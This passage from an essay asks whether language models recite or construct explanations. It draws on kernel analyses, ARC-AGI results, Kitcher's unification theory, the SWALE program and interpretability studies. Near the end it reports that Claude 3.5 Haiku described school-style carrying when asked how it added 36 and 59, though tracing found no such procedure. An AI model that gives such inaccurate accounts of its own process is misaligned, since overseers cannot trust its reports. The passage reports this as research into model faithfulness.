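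y(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here b is the untrained network's output, xᵢ is a training example, and aᵢ reflects the size of the network's error on that example during training.

The proof follows the small adjustments that training makes to the weights, a process called gradient descent. An adjustment made for the sake of one example also shifts the answer to every other question that depends on the same weights. K adds up this overlap over the whole of training:

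K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

The symbol ∇y(x) stands for how much a small change in each weight would change the answer to x. Two questions count as similar if the same weight changes affected the answers to both.

Domingos's conclusion that deep networks are roughly equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" doesn't follow in the sense relevant here, as a very small network shows. The network has a single weight w and predicts the change in skin temperature as w times the bench's temperature minus the skin's. It is trained on two steel benches: one 20 degrees colder than the skin, which cools it by 18.4 degrees, and one 40 degrees hotter, which warms it by 36.8. Training settles on w = 0.92. For a bench 10 degrees hotter than the skin, the network then predicts a rise of 9.2 degrees, a value that appears in neither training example.

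Domingos's formula gives that answer as the sum of 1.84 from the cold bench and 7.36 from the hot one. The sum is correct, but the trained network stores only one number, which it multiplies by a difference, and neither of the examples. It would be just as accurate for a bench 200 degrees hotter, far from both examples. So a prediction can be a weighted sum over training examples and also come from a single rule that the network uses for every answer.

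The formula is also less like a stored list than it looks, because the weights aᵢ depend on the question, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine, as Domingos himself remarks. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They also extend the original proof, which assumes infinitely small training steps, to finite steps, with an error that grows with the squares of the step sizes. In their experiments, networks learned some simple tasks perfectly, but when the task was to work out a shape from its boundary, they failed on shapes too unlike the training shapes. The formula covers both the successes and the failures, since it applies to anything that learns by gradient descent, so it can't be used to distinguish a model that recites from one that constructs.

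It does offer an exact similarity measure, which need not follow surface appearance. In Domingos's example, the peaks of a sine wave can be arbitrarily far apart and still count as close neighbors, because the function behaves the same way at each peak. Winter benches and sauna benches could be near or far apart by this measure, depending on what the network has learned.

### Stores of programs

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, makes a stronger version of the charge. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a language model as a database of millions of small text-processing programs memorized in training, with the prompt as an address. If someone asks for a pirate-style explanation of how to sort a list in Python, the model retrieves the knowledge about sorting, then retrieves a program for pirate style and applies it. Because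 the database is continuous, it also holds everything between any two entries, so "buccaneer" leads to a slightly different answer from "pirate".

This version allows for much more than stored sentences, since the model can apply one program to many inputs and can blend programs. Chollet objects that it stays close to its training data. He writes that for a few months after ChatGPT's release, it would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The familiar trick question compares one kilo of each, and the similar wording led ChatGPT to give the stored answer.

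Chollet thinks that everything we meet is a recombination of a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning", and that intelligence consists of extracting these and recombining them on the fly to fit a new situation. Bender and her co-authors criticize language models for recombining, whereas Chollet, in his 2025 chapter, criticizes the classic ones for being unable to recombine once training is over. These two well-known criticisms therefore can't both be used to group recombination with recitation.

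Chollet built a series of tests, called ARC-AGI, to measure the missing ability. In the early ones, the test-taker sees a few examples of one colored grid being turned into another and must apply the same change to a new grid. According to Deep Learning with Python, the scores of models that answered directly rose from 0 to only about 10 percent on the first test while the models grew about 50,000-fold. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 76 percent, and 88 percent with far more computing. Chollet accepted this as a sign of real, though inefficient, fluid intelligence.

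In March 2026 he released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. He said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that models hold more knowledge than a person but have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". The scores supported his claim for a while. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified result rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.78 percent in July.

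By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the setup also preserved its earlier reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. It also turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and tracked them in its own shorthand. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a winning score of 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier, and a score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-6.2 Astra with its reasoning preserved.

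By Chollet's own test, then, the best systems now recombine what they know in situations they have not met before. His picture of a static store may still fit a model that has to answer in one go. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is consistent with this. An earlier model's scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories, whereas a database consulted once has no earlier reasoning to keep. But the games show only what a model can do when nothing stored fits, not what it does with a question about cold benches, for which it may have hundreds of stored answers.

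### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls what language models do "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored, a model may produce a continuation that matches no stored text. He thinks this can look like reasoning because so many problems resemble ones whose solutions are in the training data.

His group's best-known test separates wording from structure. The model must plan how to restack a set of blocks. A second version replaces "pick up", "stack" and the other terms with arbitrary words but keeps the same rules, so any method that works from the rules should do equally well on both versions. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than 5 percent of the disguised ones, as one would expect if it recognized problems largely by their wording. A year later o1-preview,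 an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved about 98 percent of the ordinary problems and 53 percent of the disguised ones. The wording still made a large difference, but a model that relied on it entirely could not have solved half of the disguised problems.

Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) traced much of the progress to further training on solutions that had passed an external check, which in effect builds the checker's verdicts into the model. They warn that the intermediate text such models write is weak evidence of reasoning. On their account, the models now use retrieval for tasks that used to take reasoning. This account could be right about how the ability arose and still leave the present question open, because people also learn to reason by having their solutions checked.

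### Pictures made of patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives mathematically how certain image generators recombine old pictures into new ones. These generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To make a picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

If such a model did its job perfectly, it could only recite. At each step, the ideal method compares the noisy image with every training image and moves toward their weighted average:

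target = Σᵢ Wᵢ × (training image i)

The weight Wᵢ is larger for training images closer to the current one. Each step toward the closest image increases that image's weight, so the process ends at a copy of a single training image.

Real models produce new pictures because their design prevents them from following the ideal method. In a convolutional network, each pixel depends only on a small window around it, and the network treats all parts of the image alike. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best method under these two restrictions. It does the same calculation as the ideal method, but separately for each window and with patches of training images instead of whole images. The output can therefore be a mosaic, with patches from different training images in distant windows.

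In the simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image, and the windows are three pixels by three. Each pixel in the finished picture must then match the majority color in its window. A single black pixel on white fails because the other eight pixels in its window are white. A vertical black stripe two pixels wide passes because six of the nine pixels in each black pixel's window are black. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and its edges wrap around, the two training images allow nearly 4.9 million pictures made only of vertical stripes.

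Kamb and Ganguli then ran their formula and the trained networks from the same starting noise and compared the pictures. Once they had matched the window size to the networks, the formula typically accounted for about 90 percent or more of the variation in the pixels, on small images of digits, clothes, objects and faces. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late steps the windows are only about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture becomes a leg or not without information about how many legs there are already.

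This is a nearly pure case of recombination without construction. The process joins real pieces smoothly but doesn't account for what the whole picture requires. An explanation could fail in the same way if each sentence followed well from the one before it but the conclusion contradicted the first premise.

The result doesn't carry over to language models, though, because it depends on a restriction they lack. Their attention mechanism can link tokens however far apart they are. When Kamb and Ganguli tried their formula on an image generator with attention, it accounted for 77 percent of the variation, against 48 percent for the copying method, and the network often produced a coherent object where the formula predicted a mosaic. They have no full theory of how attention does this. Image patches also fit together if their pixels match, whereas the parts of an explanation have to fit the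 facts. A sentence about heat flow may read smoothly even if it gets the direction backwards.

### Reciting and generalizing in the same network

A single image generator can also do several of these things at once. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, sorted generated images into three groups. Memorized images lie very close to a training image. "Spurious" images are not that close to any training image, but the model repeatedly produces near-copies of them. Generalized images do not closely resemble any training image or any of the model's other outputs.

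With little training data, the networks mostly memorized. As Pham added data, memorized images became rarer and generalized ones more common, with spurious images appearing at intermediate amounts of data. Larger networks needed more data before this transition began, because they could memorize more. Around the transition, the same network produced all three kinds of image.

Spurious images are new, and can be blends of stored images, but they behave like memories in that the model returns to the same one from different starting noise. An explanation could be similar if a model had fused two texts in training and now produced the fused version whenever the topic came up. That version would not be in the training data, but the model would still be reciting it. Pham also finds that memorization and generalization coexist in language models that generate text by diffusion. The usual language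 models write one token after another instead, but it seems likely that for them, too, one should ask about a particular answer rather than the model as a whole.

### Brains that interpolate

The charge that language models interpolate is much weaker if people interpolate too. Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argued in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020) that they do. In their view, the brain did not have to evolve to find the kind of simple model scientists usually look for, such as a law of motion with a few meaningful parameters. It has enormous numbers of adjustable connections and a constant stream of experience, so it can fit the world directly. It will respond well to anything within the range it has sampled densely, but may fail outside that range. They argued that neither brains nor artificial networks need explicit rules to succeed, and that the apparent rules are our own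 summary of a very good fit.

Chollet's chapter takes the opposite view of people. He writes that a network learning to cross streets by trial and error would have to die thousands of times, while people learn without dying once because they can model situations they have never been in. Bonnasse-Gahot likewise contrasts his classifiers' dependence on nearby examples with human generalization. A defender of direct fit could reply that a child at the curb already has years of experience with moving objects and a brain shaped by evolution, so the sampling is denser than a count of street crossings suggests. But this reply makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any success can be credited to some earlier experience.

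The amount of data is a more serious difficulty for explanations. People sample faces, speech and the feel of cold metal densely, so direct fit plausibly explains how they recognize them, but people do not sample explanations densely. Someone may hear only once why metal feels cold and still work out what will happen in a sauna. Hasson and his co-authors leave room for this, because they treat direct fit as the starting point for understanding higher thought and say that deliberate reasoning has to arise from it. If they are right, a system built entirely from interpolation can construct explanations, since people are such systems. If they are wrong about people, researchers still have to show what else people do.

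## Is filling in a stored explanatory template a way of explaining?

Someone who has memorized the template "first compare the bench with the skin" still has to find the two temperatures and compare them to get an answer. In the 1980s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher developed a theory that science explains things by filling in templates like this one.

Kitcher (1981) proposed the unification theory in *Explanatory Unification* to avoid familiar objections to the "covering law" model. Under that model, which Carl Hempel made famous, explaining a fact means deriving it from premises that include at least one law of nature. Kitcher kept the idea that explanations are derivations, but denied that anyone can tell whether a derivation explains by looking at it alone. In his longer statement of 1989, *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, a derivation explains its conclusion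 if it belongs to the "explanatory store", the set of derivations that best unifies what scientists believe at the time. One set unifies better than another if it reaches more conclusions with fewer patterns of argument, and if those patterns are strict enough that the arguments following them are really alike.

### What a pattern consists of

Kitcher's argument patterns have three parts:

- a *schematic argument*, which is a list of sentences with letters in place of some of the words;
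- *filling instructions*, which specify what kind of expression may replace each letter;
- a *classification*, which records which sentences are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules.

One of his patterns explains why two groups of organisms share a trait by tracing it to a common ancestor. Bats and birds, for example, both have a single bone in the upper forelimb.

| Step in the pattern | Filled in for bats and birds |
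|---|---|
| 1. Groups G and G* share an ancestral species S | Bats and birds share an ancestor, an early land animal |
| 2. Nearly every member of S had trait P | Nearly all those animals had a single bone in the upper forelimb |
| 3. P persisted from S down to G | The single bone persisted down to bats |
| 4. P persisted from S down to G* | The single bone persisted down to birds |
| 5. Parents with P nearly always have offspring with P | Parents with the single bone nearly always have offspring with it |
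| 6. So nearly all of G and G* have P | So nearly all bats and birds have it |

The filling instructions require the names of two groups, a trait, and a species. Under the classification, the first five steps are premises. The sixth follows by mathematical induction, since nearly all the ancestors had the bone and each species in the line passed it on to the next.

Now suppose the question is why bats and birds both have wings. Wings are a trait, so someone could substitute "wings" for P without breaking any filling instruction. But the second step would be false, because the last common ancestor of bats and birds lived more than 300 million years ago and had no wings, and the two groups evolved them separately. Kitcher's theory excludes this argument because a derivation may use only premises that scientists accept. However, the pattern doesn't include the fact that the ancestor had no wings,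 so whoever fills it in has to know that already or find it out.

The stricter a pattern is, the less its user has left to find out. Kitcher notes that if the conditions are as strict as possible, only one argument meets them. Someone who uses that pattern is reciting the argument. If the conditions are as loose as possible, any argument fits, so the pattern doesn't help in finding one. Useful templates lie between these extremes, which is why they are hard to classify as recitation or construction.

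The theory also accounts for Feynman's students. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, observed that students often know the statements of a theory but can't do the exercises at the end of the chapter. Kitcher concludes from this that knowing a theory includes having absorbed its argument patterns. He also considers a person's views about explanation incoherent if they use a pattern to explain the path of Mars but reject what the same pattern yields for Venus. By this standard, someone who correctly explains why the metal bench feels cold but denies that metal would feel hotter in a sauna hasn't absorbed the pattern for benches.

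Kitcher's theory is about arguments, though, and an argument follows a pattern whether somebody worked it out or copied it from a textbook. So the theory supports the claim that a filled-in template is an explanation, in the sense of a text that explains, but it does not establish that the person who filled it in constructed the explanation. That depends on whether they worked out what belonged in the blanks or had memorized that too.

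### Statements that explain themselves

Kitcher's critics doubt even the claim about texts. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, presses a problem that Kitcher himself had raised in 1981. Consider the pattern

α, therefore α

with the instruction to replace α with any accepted statement. This one pattern yields every conclusion there is, but it is so loose that it hardly unifies anything. Unfortunately, one can tighten it. Take a respectable pattern, such as the one about common ancestors, and collect all the conclusions it yields. Then replace the pattern with "α, therefore α" and require α to be one of those conclusions. The new pattern yields the same conclusions as the old one and is at least as strict. If we do the same to every other pattern, we end up with a store that unifies just as well as the original and in which every fact explains itself.

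Kitcher replied that unification is spurious if loosening the filling instructions would let the pattern yield any sentence. Gijsbers shows that this rule allows some bad patterns. The pattern "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" passes because it can only yield sentences about things bigger than the moon. The rule also excludes the pattern "α; if α, then β; therefore β", which sometimes explains. For example, we can explain why a rose is red by saying that John planted it and that he plants only red roses. Gijsbers finds more promise in a rival theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, in which a derivation counts as better if it reduces the number of facts that nobody has derived from anything else, which deriving a fact from itself doesn't do.

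The trick moves everything needed to reach a conclusion into the filling instructions. To follow the instruction that α must be one of the old pattern's conclusions, one needs either the old pattern or a complete list of its conclusions, which is a lookup table. We therefore learn little about a system from hearing that it uses only a few templates, unless we also know how it fills them. A language model that completed "The metal bench feels cold because…" with "it is cold to the touch" would have filled in a template smoothly without explaining why the bench feels cold.

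A similar trick disguises two patterns as one. In Kitcher's example, a magician has "hexed" some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, but the hex doesn't explain why. If we allow explanations by hexing, we still need the ordinary chemical pattern for unhexed salt, so we use two patterns where one would do. Someone could try to avoid this by inventing a property that salt has if it is "either hexed, or is unhexed and has molecular structure NaCl", and using a single pattern for everything with that property. Kitcher rules this out by requiring that the terms in a pattern be "projectable", which roughly means that observing some cases supports conclusions about others. The memorized rule "colder at room temperature, hotter in a sauna" has the same defect, because it joins two stored answers into what looks like one template. It fails for a hand just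 out of cold water.

### Flagpoles and shadows

If the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, a 10-meter flagpole casts a shadow about 11.9 meters long. One can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole:

shadow = height / tan(40°)

One can equally derive the height from the shadow by multiplying instead of dividing. But the height explains the shadow, and the shadow does not explain the height. The formula for the benches can also run backwards. If touching steel brings skin from 33 °C to 12 °C, the bench must have been at

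33 + (12 − 33) / 0.92

or about 10 °C. This would be a clumsy way to take the bench's temperature, and it is no explanation of why the bench was that cold. The night air explains that.

Kitcher thinks that unification accounts for the difference. We normally explain an object's size by how it originated and what has happened to it since, and this pattern works for towers, organisms and mountain ranges alike. Adding a second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would give us more patterns but no new conclusions, and using only the shadow pattern would lose conclusions, since unlit objects cast no shadows. Someone could object that even an unlit tower has a disposition to cast a certain shadow if light fell on it. Kitcher replies that such dispositions have too little in common to form a single pattern. For an embryo's gut, the disposition would be to cast a shadow after somebody had sectioned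 and unrolled it, and a DNA molecule would have to be coated and exposed to radiation.

This defense works only because shadows are an awkward source of information about size. Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that the theory cannot account for the direction of explanation. James Woodward describes Barnes's solar system example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. Using Newton's laws, one can derive the planets' positions next year from their positions and velocities today, and their positions today from their positions and velocities next year. There are as many derivations in one direction as in the other, so neither set is more unified, yet we ordinarily think that the earlier state explains the later one and not the reverse. Kitcher can't reply that the theory is right to find no preferred direction because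 fundamental physics has none, since he claims to recover our ordinary judgments about causes.

Barnes's objection seems to me to show conclusively that the direction of explanation can't be derived from unification alone. It is less damaging to the use of templates, because a template can include the direction, as "Explain the size of a thing by its origin and development" does. A system that had learned only which quantities go together would fill in the flagpole formula equally well both ways, and would need more information to choose which result to offer as an explanation. Most people get that information from others. Kitcher himself says that we gain our everyday causal knowledge by "absorbing the lore of our community". A language model that learned the direction from its training text would have learned it in much the same way, so this kind of borrowing can't distinguish models from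 people.

### Well-filled templates that miss the cause

Gijsbers imagines that all we know about a town comes from a list of its inhabitants, their clubs, and whether they are bald. John belongs to the local Rotary club, and all its members are bald. We can derive from these two premises that John is bald. The same pattern works for every other member, so it yields many conclusions that we could not otherwise derive. If the club is large enough, adding the pattern makes our beliefs more unified, and Kitcher has to accept it as explanatory. But although the premises are true and the conclusion follows, John's membership did not cause his baldness.

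More generally, Woodward worries that what Kitcher calls unification may only be compression, which means representing many cases by something shorter than a list of them. For example, psychologists can summarize the correlations between people's scores on different intelligence tests by giving each test one number, its "loading" on a common factor called g. If a single factor accounts for the correlations, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 yield a correlation of 0.56. With ten tests, ten loadings are enough to derive all 45 correlations by the same pattern. It is doubtful that these derivations alone reveal anything about what *causes* people to do well on the tests.

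David Lewis pressed the causal theorist's point by asking Kitcher what happens if the world isn't unified. If the real causes of things have little in common, the tidiest set of derivations may leave some of them out. Kitcher answers that there is no causal order independent of our best systematization for the derivations to miss. In his view, the causal "because" always derives from the explanatory "because". This is consistent, but it is a lot to accept in order to keep the theory, and it doesn't help with the Rotary, where unification gives the wrong answer even with every known fact included.

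On Kitcher's view, a system with the best possible templates would contain everything there is to know about causes. The Rotary example suggests that the causal theorists are right instead, and that such a system could fill in its templates flawlessly and still need another way to find out what would happen if John left the club. Training a language model to predict text rewards it for picking up regularities whether or not they reflect causes. But causal theorists don't object to templates as such. The common-ancestor pattern records how inheritance works, and when its premises are true of bats and birds, the result is an explanation on either theory.

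### A program that explained a racehorse's death

Kitcher describes finished arguments, not how someone finds the right pattern or what they do when none of their patterns quite fits. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale worked on these questions in the same decade by building programs that explained events in stories. Schank and Leake (1989), in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, point out that people asked why a team lost choose from standard answers, such as overconfidence or injuries to key players, and rarely reason from first principles.

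Schank and Leake call such stored answers "explanation patterns". Each pattern includes the kind of surprise it explains, the conditions under which it probably applies, and a chain of beliefs that leads to the surprising event. In the pattern "killed for the insurance money", for example, the beneficiary dislikes the policyholder and wants money, inheriting would provide it, and inheriting requires the policyholder's death. Because the chain has separate links, a program can replace one and keep the others.

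Their program, SWALE, is named after the best three-year-old racehorse of 1984. He was found dead in his stall about a week after winning the Belmont Stakes, and nobody ever discovered why.

The program had a stored outline of a racehorse's life, in which the horse races for a few years, moves to a stud farm and dies some years after that. Swale's death came during the racing years, so the program classified it as premature and searched for stored explanations of premature deaths in animals. One was that a car had run the animal over, but people supervise racehorses too carefully for that. The program then searched for explanations connected with anything unusual about Swale. He had been in excellent physical condition, and this led it to the runner Jim Fixx, whose death it had stored under the same feature:

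jogging → running → exertion, and exertion + heart defect → heart attack → death

SWALE put the horse in Fixx's place and checked the chain. The first link failed because joggers are normally human. The program's repair strategy for this type of failure was to replace the unsuitable activity with one that the new character often engages in and that has the same effect. Jogging had been the reason to believe that Fixx was running. The program listed two regular activities for Swale, racing and eating oats, and tried both. Only racing supported the belief that Swale was running. The repaired explanation was that racing had overtaxed a defective heart.

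When the program evaluated this version, it found no conflict with its other beliefs but also no evidence of a heart defect, so it looked for alternatives and found the old wives' tale that too much sex will kill you. Racehorses do not breed during their racing years, so the program replaced sex with the anticipation of sex and added other patterns to connect that with death. This produced three more hypotheses: Swale had become depressed and killed himself, had been distracted and had an accident, or had suffered a heart attack from excitement. The program rejected suicide because it assumed that animals can't foresee the effects of things they haven't experienced, and it rejected the accident because Swale was supervised. It preferred the racing explanation to the excitement one because it could confirm that Swale had run.

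Retrieval alone would have produced the explanation that Swale died from jogging. The program went beyond retrieval when it replaced jogging with racing, because that choice depended on what jogging had contributed to the old explanation and what in Swale's life could play the same role. Its designers had stored the repair strategy, the two activities and the effects of running, so the result was recombination. But if construction means working out which considerations bear on a case and how they connect, the program also constructed one link of the explanation.

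That is a modest achievement. The program had little room for error because it had only two activities to choose from, one of which was eating oats, and the researchers had supplied all its information about horses. This is a reason to give the researchers much of the credit, as with the pun in Block's machine. But the replacement still wasn't a lookup, because they hadn't stored a finished explanation of Swale's death.

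The program then compared the new explanation with the old one, found that jogging and racing are both forms of physical exertion, and stored a general version that covered both. When it later received a story about Last Chance Louie, a racehorse that died a few weeks after the Kentucky Derby, it retrieved the general version, checked it and applied it unchanged. SWALE gave essentially the same explanation for both horses, so nobody could tell from reading the explanations that it had to work out a link for Swale but only had to fill in a name for Louie.

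The program's checks also address some of the problems with Kitcher's theory. An explanation of a premature death had to include something that would make death come earlier than expected, so "Swale died because he died" would have failed. The links in a chain also had a direction, from exertion to heart attack. But the program could test a proposed cause only against its own stored rules and facts. It accepted that Swale had a heart defect, though no one had found one, because nothing in its memory contradicted this.

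An earlier paper from the project, *Modifying Explanations to Understand Stories* (Kass, 1986), places altering stored patterns between two older methods. Programs that only applied stored patterns were efficient but inflexible, while programs that chained inferences together from scratch were flexible but slow. Altering the patterns was meant to be more flexible than the first method and faster than the second. On this view, there is no sharp boundary between retrieving an explanation and reasoning one out, and a program can do more or less reasoning depending on how badly its patterns fit.

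### Students' schemas

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson came to a similar view of people by studying how students explain biological evolution. He argued that they have a repertoire of explanation schemas, abstract outlines of how a kind of change comes about, and explain a particular case by choosing a schema and spelling it out for that case. A student explaining how an animal came to have thick fur might use the schema of natural selection, or the mistaken one in which animals develop a trait because they need it.

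If Ohlsson is right, learning to explain partly means acquiring better schemas, and a student who correctly applies the natural selection schema to a new animal is doing what a biology teacher hopes for. It would be odd to call that recitation just because the student already knew the schema. But recurring patterns in students' answers don't show how much each student worked out. One may have considered which animals in a cold climate would leave more offspring, while another may have remembered a paragraph about polar bears and changed the animal's name.

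People also apply patterns that don't fit. Schank and Leake recount an argument in which a man who had fought in the Second World War explained to an opponent of a later war that it was now the younger generation's turn. He filled in a stored pattern without checking whether anything about the new war called for it, a check that SWALE, despite its limits, would have run.

### Selecting an explanation and creating one

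Abduction is inferring from a fact to something that would explain it. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguishes selective abduction from creative abduction. In *selective* abduction, one chooses the best of the explanations already available, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to known diseases. In *creative* abduction, one introduces a new concept or theoretical model, as Newton did when he explained the tides and the orbits of the planets by universal gravitation.

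SWALE was selecting when it retrieved the death of Jim Fixx, and again when it chose racing over excitement. The altered explanation is harder to classify. It wasn't in the program's library until SWALE replaced jogging with racing, so SWALE couldn't have selected it. But SWALE didn't introduce a new concept either, because it already had the concepts of racing, exertion and heart defects. It connected known causes in a new way, which is more than the doctor does but less than Newton did.

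Defining "available" more precisely does not give a satisfactory way to classify the case. If the word covers everything the program could reach by altering its stored patterns, then SWALE only selected. But by that definition, a mathematician who finds a proof from known axioms has also only selected it, because every such proof was already available. If the word covers only what the library literally contains, then SWALE was creative even about Last Chance Louie, since no stored explanation had his name in it.

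Neither result is believable, so it is more useful to compare what each alteration required. To insert Louie's name into the pattern, the program only had to check that he was a racehorse. To replace jogging with racing, it had to use the fact that jogging had made Fixx run.

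## What do language models do inside when they put an explanation together?

Schank and Leake knew which link SWALE had replaced because they had written the program. Nobody writes the steps that a language model takes from question to answer, so researchers have to find them by experiment. They can trace an answer back to the training documents that influenced it, or change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Millière and Buckner note that finding information in a model's activity does not show that the model uses it. Most of these experiments concern arithmetic or simple facts, because those answers are easy to check, and their results apply only partly to explanations.

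### Documents with answers and documents with methods

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 that take some mathematical reasoning, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. They ranked 5 million passages from the training data by their influence on each answer.

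The exact way to measure a passage's influence would be to train the model again without it, which would be far too expensive to do for every passage. Ruis and colleagues estimated the result instead:

influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) describes how training on passage x pushes each weight, and ∇f describes how the log of the answer's probability changes with each weight. The matrix H corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. As in Domingos's formula, a passage has a large influence if it pushed the weights the answer depends on.

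For the smaller model, the 500 most influential passages contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. Ruis and colleagues counted an answer as found even if its steps were in separate passages, for example if one passage had 7 − 4 = 3 and another had 3 × 7 = 21. The low figures for reasoning therefore also count against the idea that the models joined memorized answers to single steps. The training data did contain such answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the answer to a step in passages outside the top 500.

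The influential passages for reasoning questions usually showed how to do the calculation, often with different numbers. For the slope questions, a passage that gave the method, as a formula or code, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. The same passages tended to influence every question of the same kind, which was mostly not true of the factual questions.

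The 5 million passages were only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare passages that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums with such small numbers. They also left out the later training on example questions and answers.

The slope formula is a template with four values to fill in, and the question specifies which template to use. A model might similarly learn to compare a bench with skin from many passages about heat that compare other objects with skin. But someone who asks about the sauna does not mention that comparison, and the study did not test whether a model can work out on its own which method a question requires. Explanations also need facts, and the models did rely on passages that contained the answer for those.

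### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in such a network usually serves several unrelated purposes, so they trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for one recognizable thing, such as Texas. They then traced how features influenced one another on the way to an answer, and tested these influences by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

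Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, which it might have remembered from a similar sentence. Tracing the model's computation suggested that it took two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

The Dallas experiment is better evidence that models join fragments than the Eiffel Tower experiment, because the researchers changed an intermediate conclusion, Texas, that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The model combined "Dallas is in Texas" with "the capital of Texas is Austin", and it could apply the second step to a different state. It also used a stored association directly from Dallas to Austin at the same time, so its answer came only partly from joining the two facts.

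The capital question calls for the same two steps whichever city it names, much as a name and a predicate combine in only one way in Evans's language. The model came closer to explaining in a medical case. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances.

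The description never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but features for it had become active, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. Features for that diagnosis had also been active from the start. The model wrote that it made its original suggestion because the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, and the preeclampsia features had in fact contributed to that suggestion.

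This was a textbook case, and matching symptoms to a known disease is what Schurz calls selective abduction. In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and gave an equally orderly list of reasons. But the symptoms had only weakly activated the features for acute coronary syndrome, one of the diagnoses behind its suggestion. A reader could not have distinguished the two cases by reading the model's reasons.

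Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the cases where their method worked. They say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. Their examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can reach an answer through intermediate conclusions, but not how often it does.

### Adding one way and explaining another

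When asked for 36 + 59, the same model answered 95. Internally, one path estimated the sum as "near 92". Another worked out the last digit from the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The answer, 95, is the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. But they had found no such procedure when they traced its computation. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions and learned to add because training rewarded correct sums, so the two didn't have to match.

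The model's reply contains the correct numbers for this sum, so the model had to fill in a template. The reply correctly explains why 36 plus 59 makes 95, but it is false as an explanation of how the model arrived at 95. As an account of its own process, it is also a recitation, because the model took the description from what people say about adding, not from the process it was supposed to describe.

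The addition example doesn't mean that the model's explanations of other things are recitations. A metal bench feels cold because of facts about benches and skin, and a model could work those out without being able to report how it did so. But the example does make a model's account of its own reasoning much weaker evidence of how it reasoned. If a model writes that it first compared the bench with the skin, this is poor evidence that it made the comparison.

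The model also used the memorized entry for 6 and 9 in many contexts. The entry became active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of an observation, and in a list of references, where it had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The entry is a lookup table for single digits, but it is also a causal structure that different tasks share, since changing it changes answers that have little else in common.

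### Many small rules

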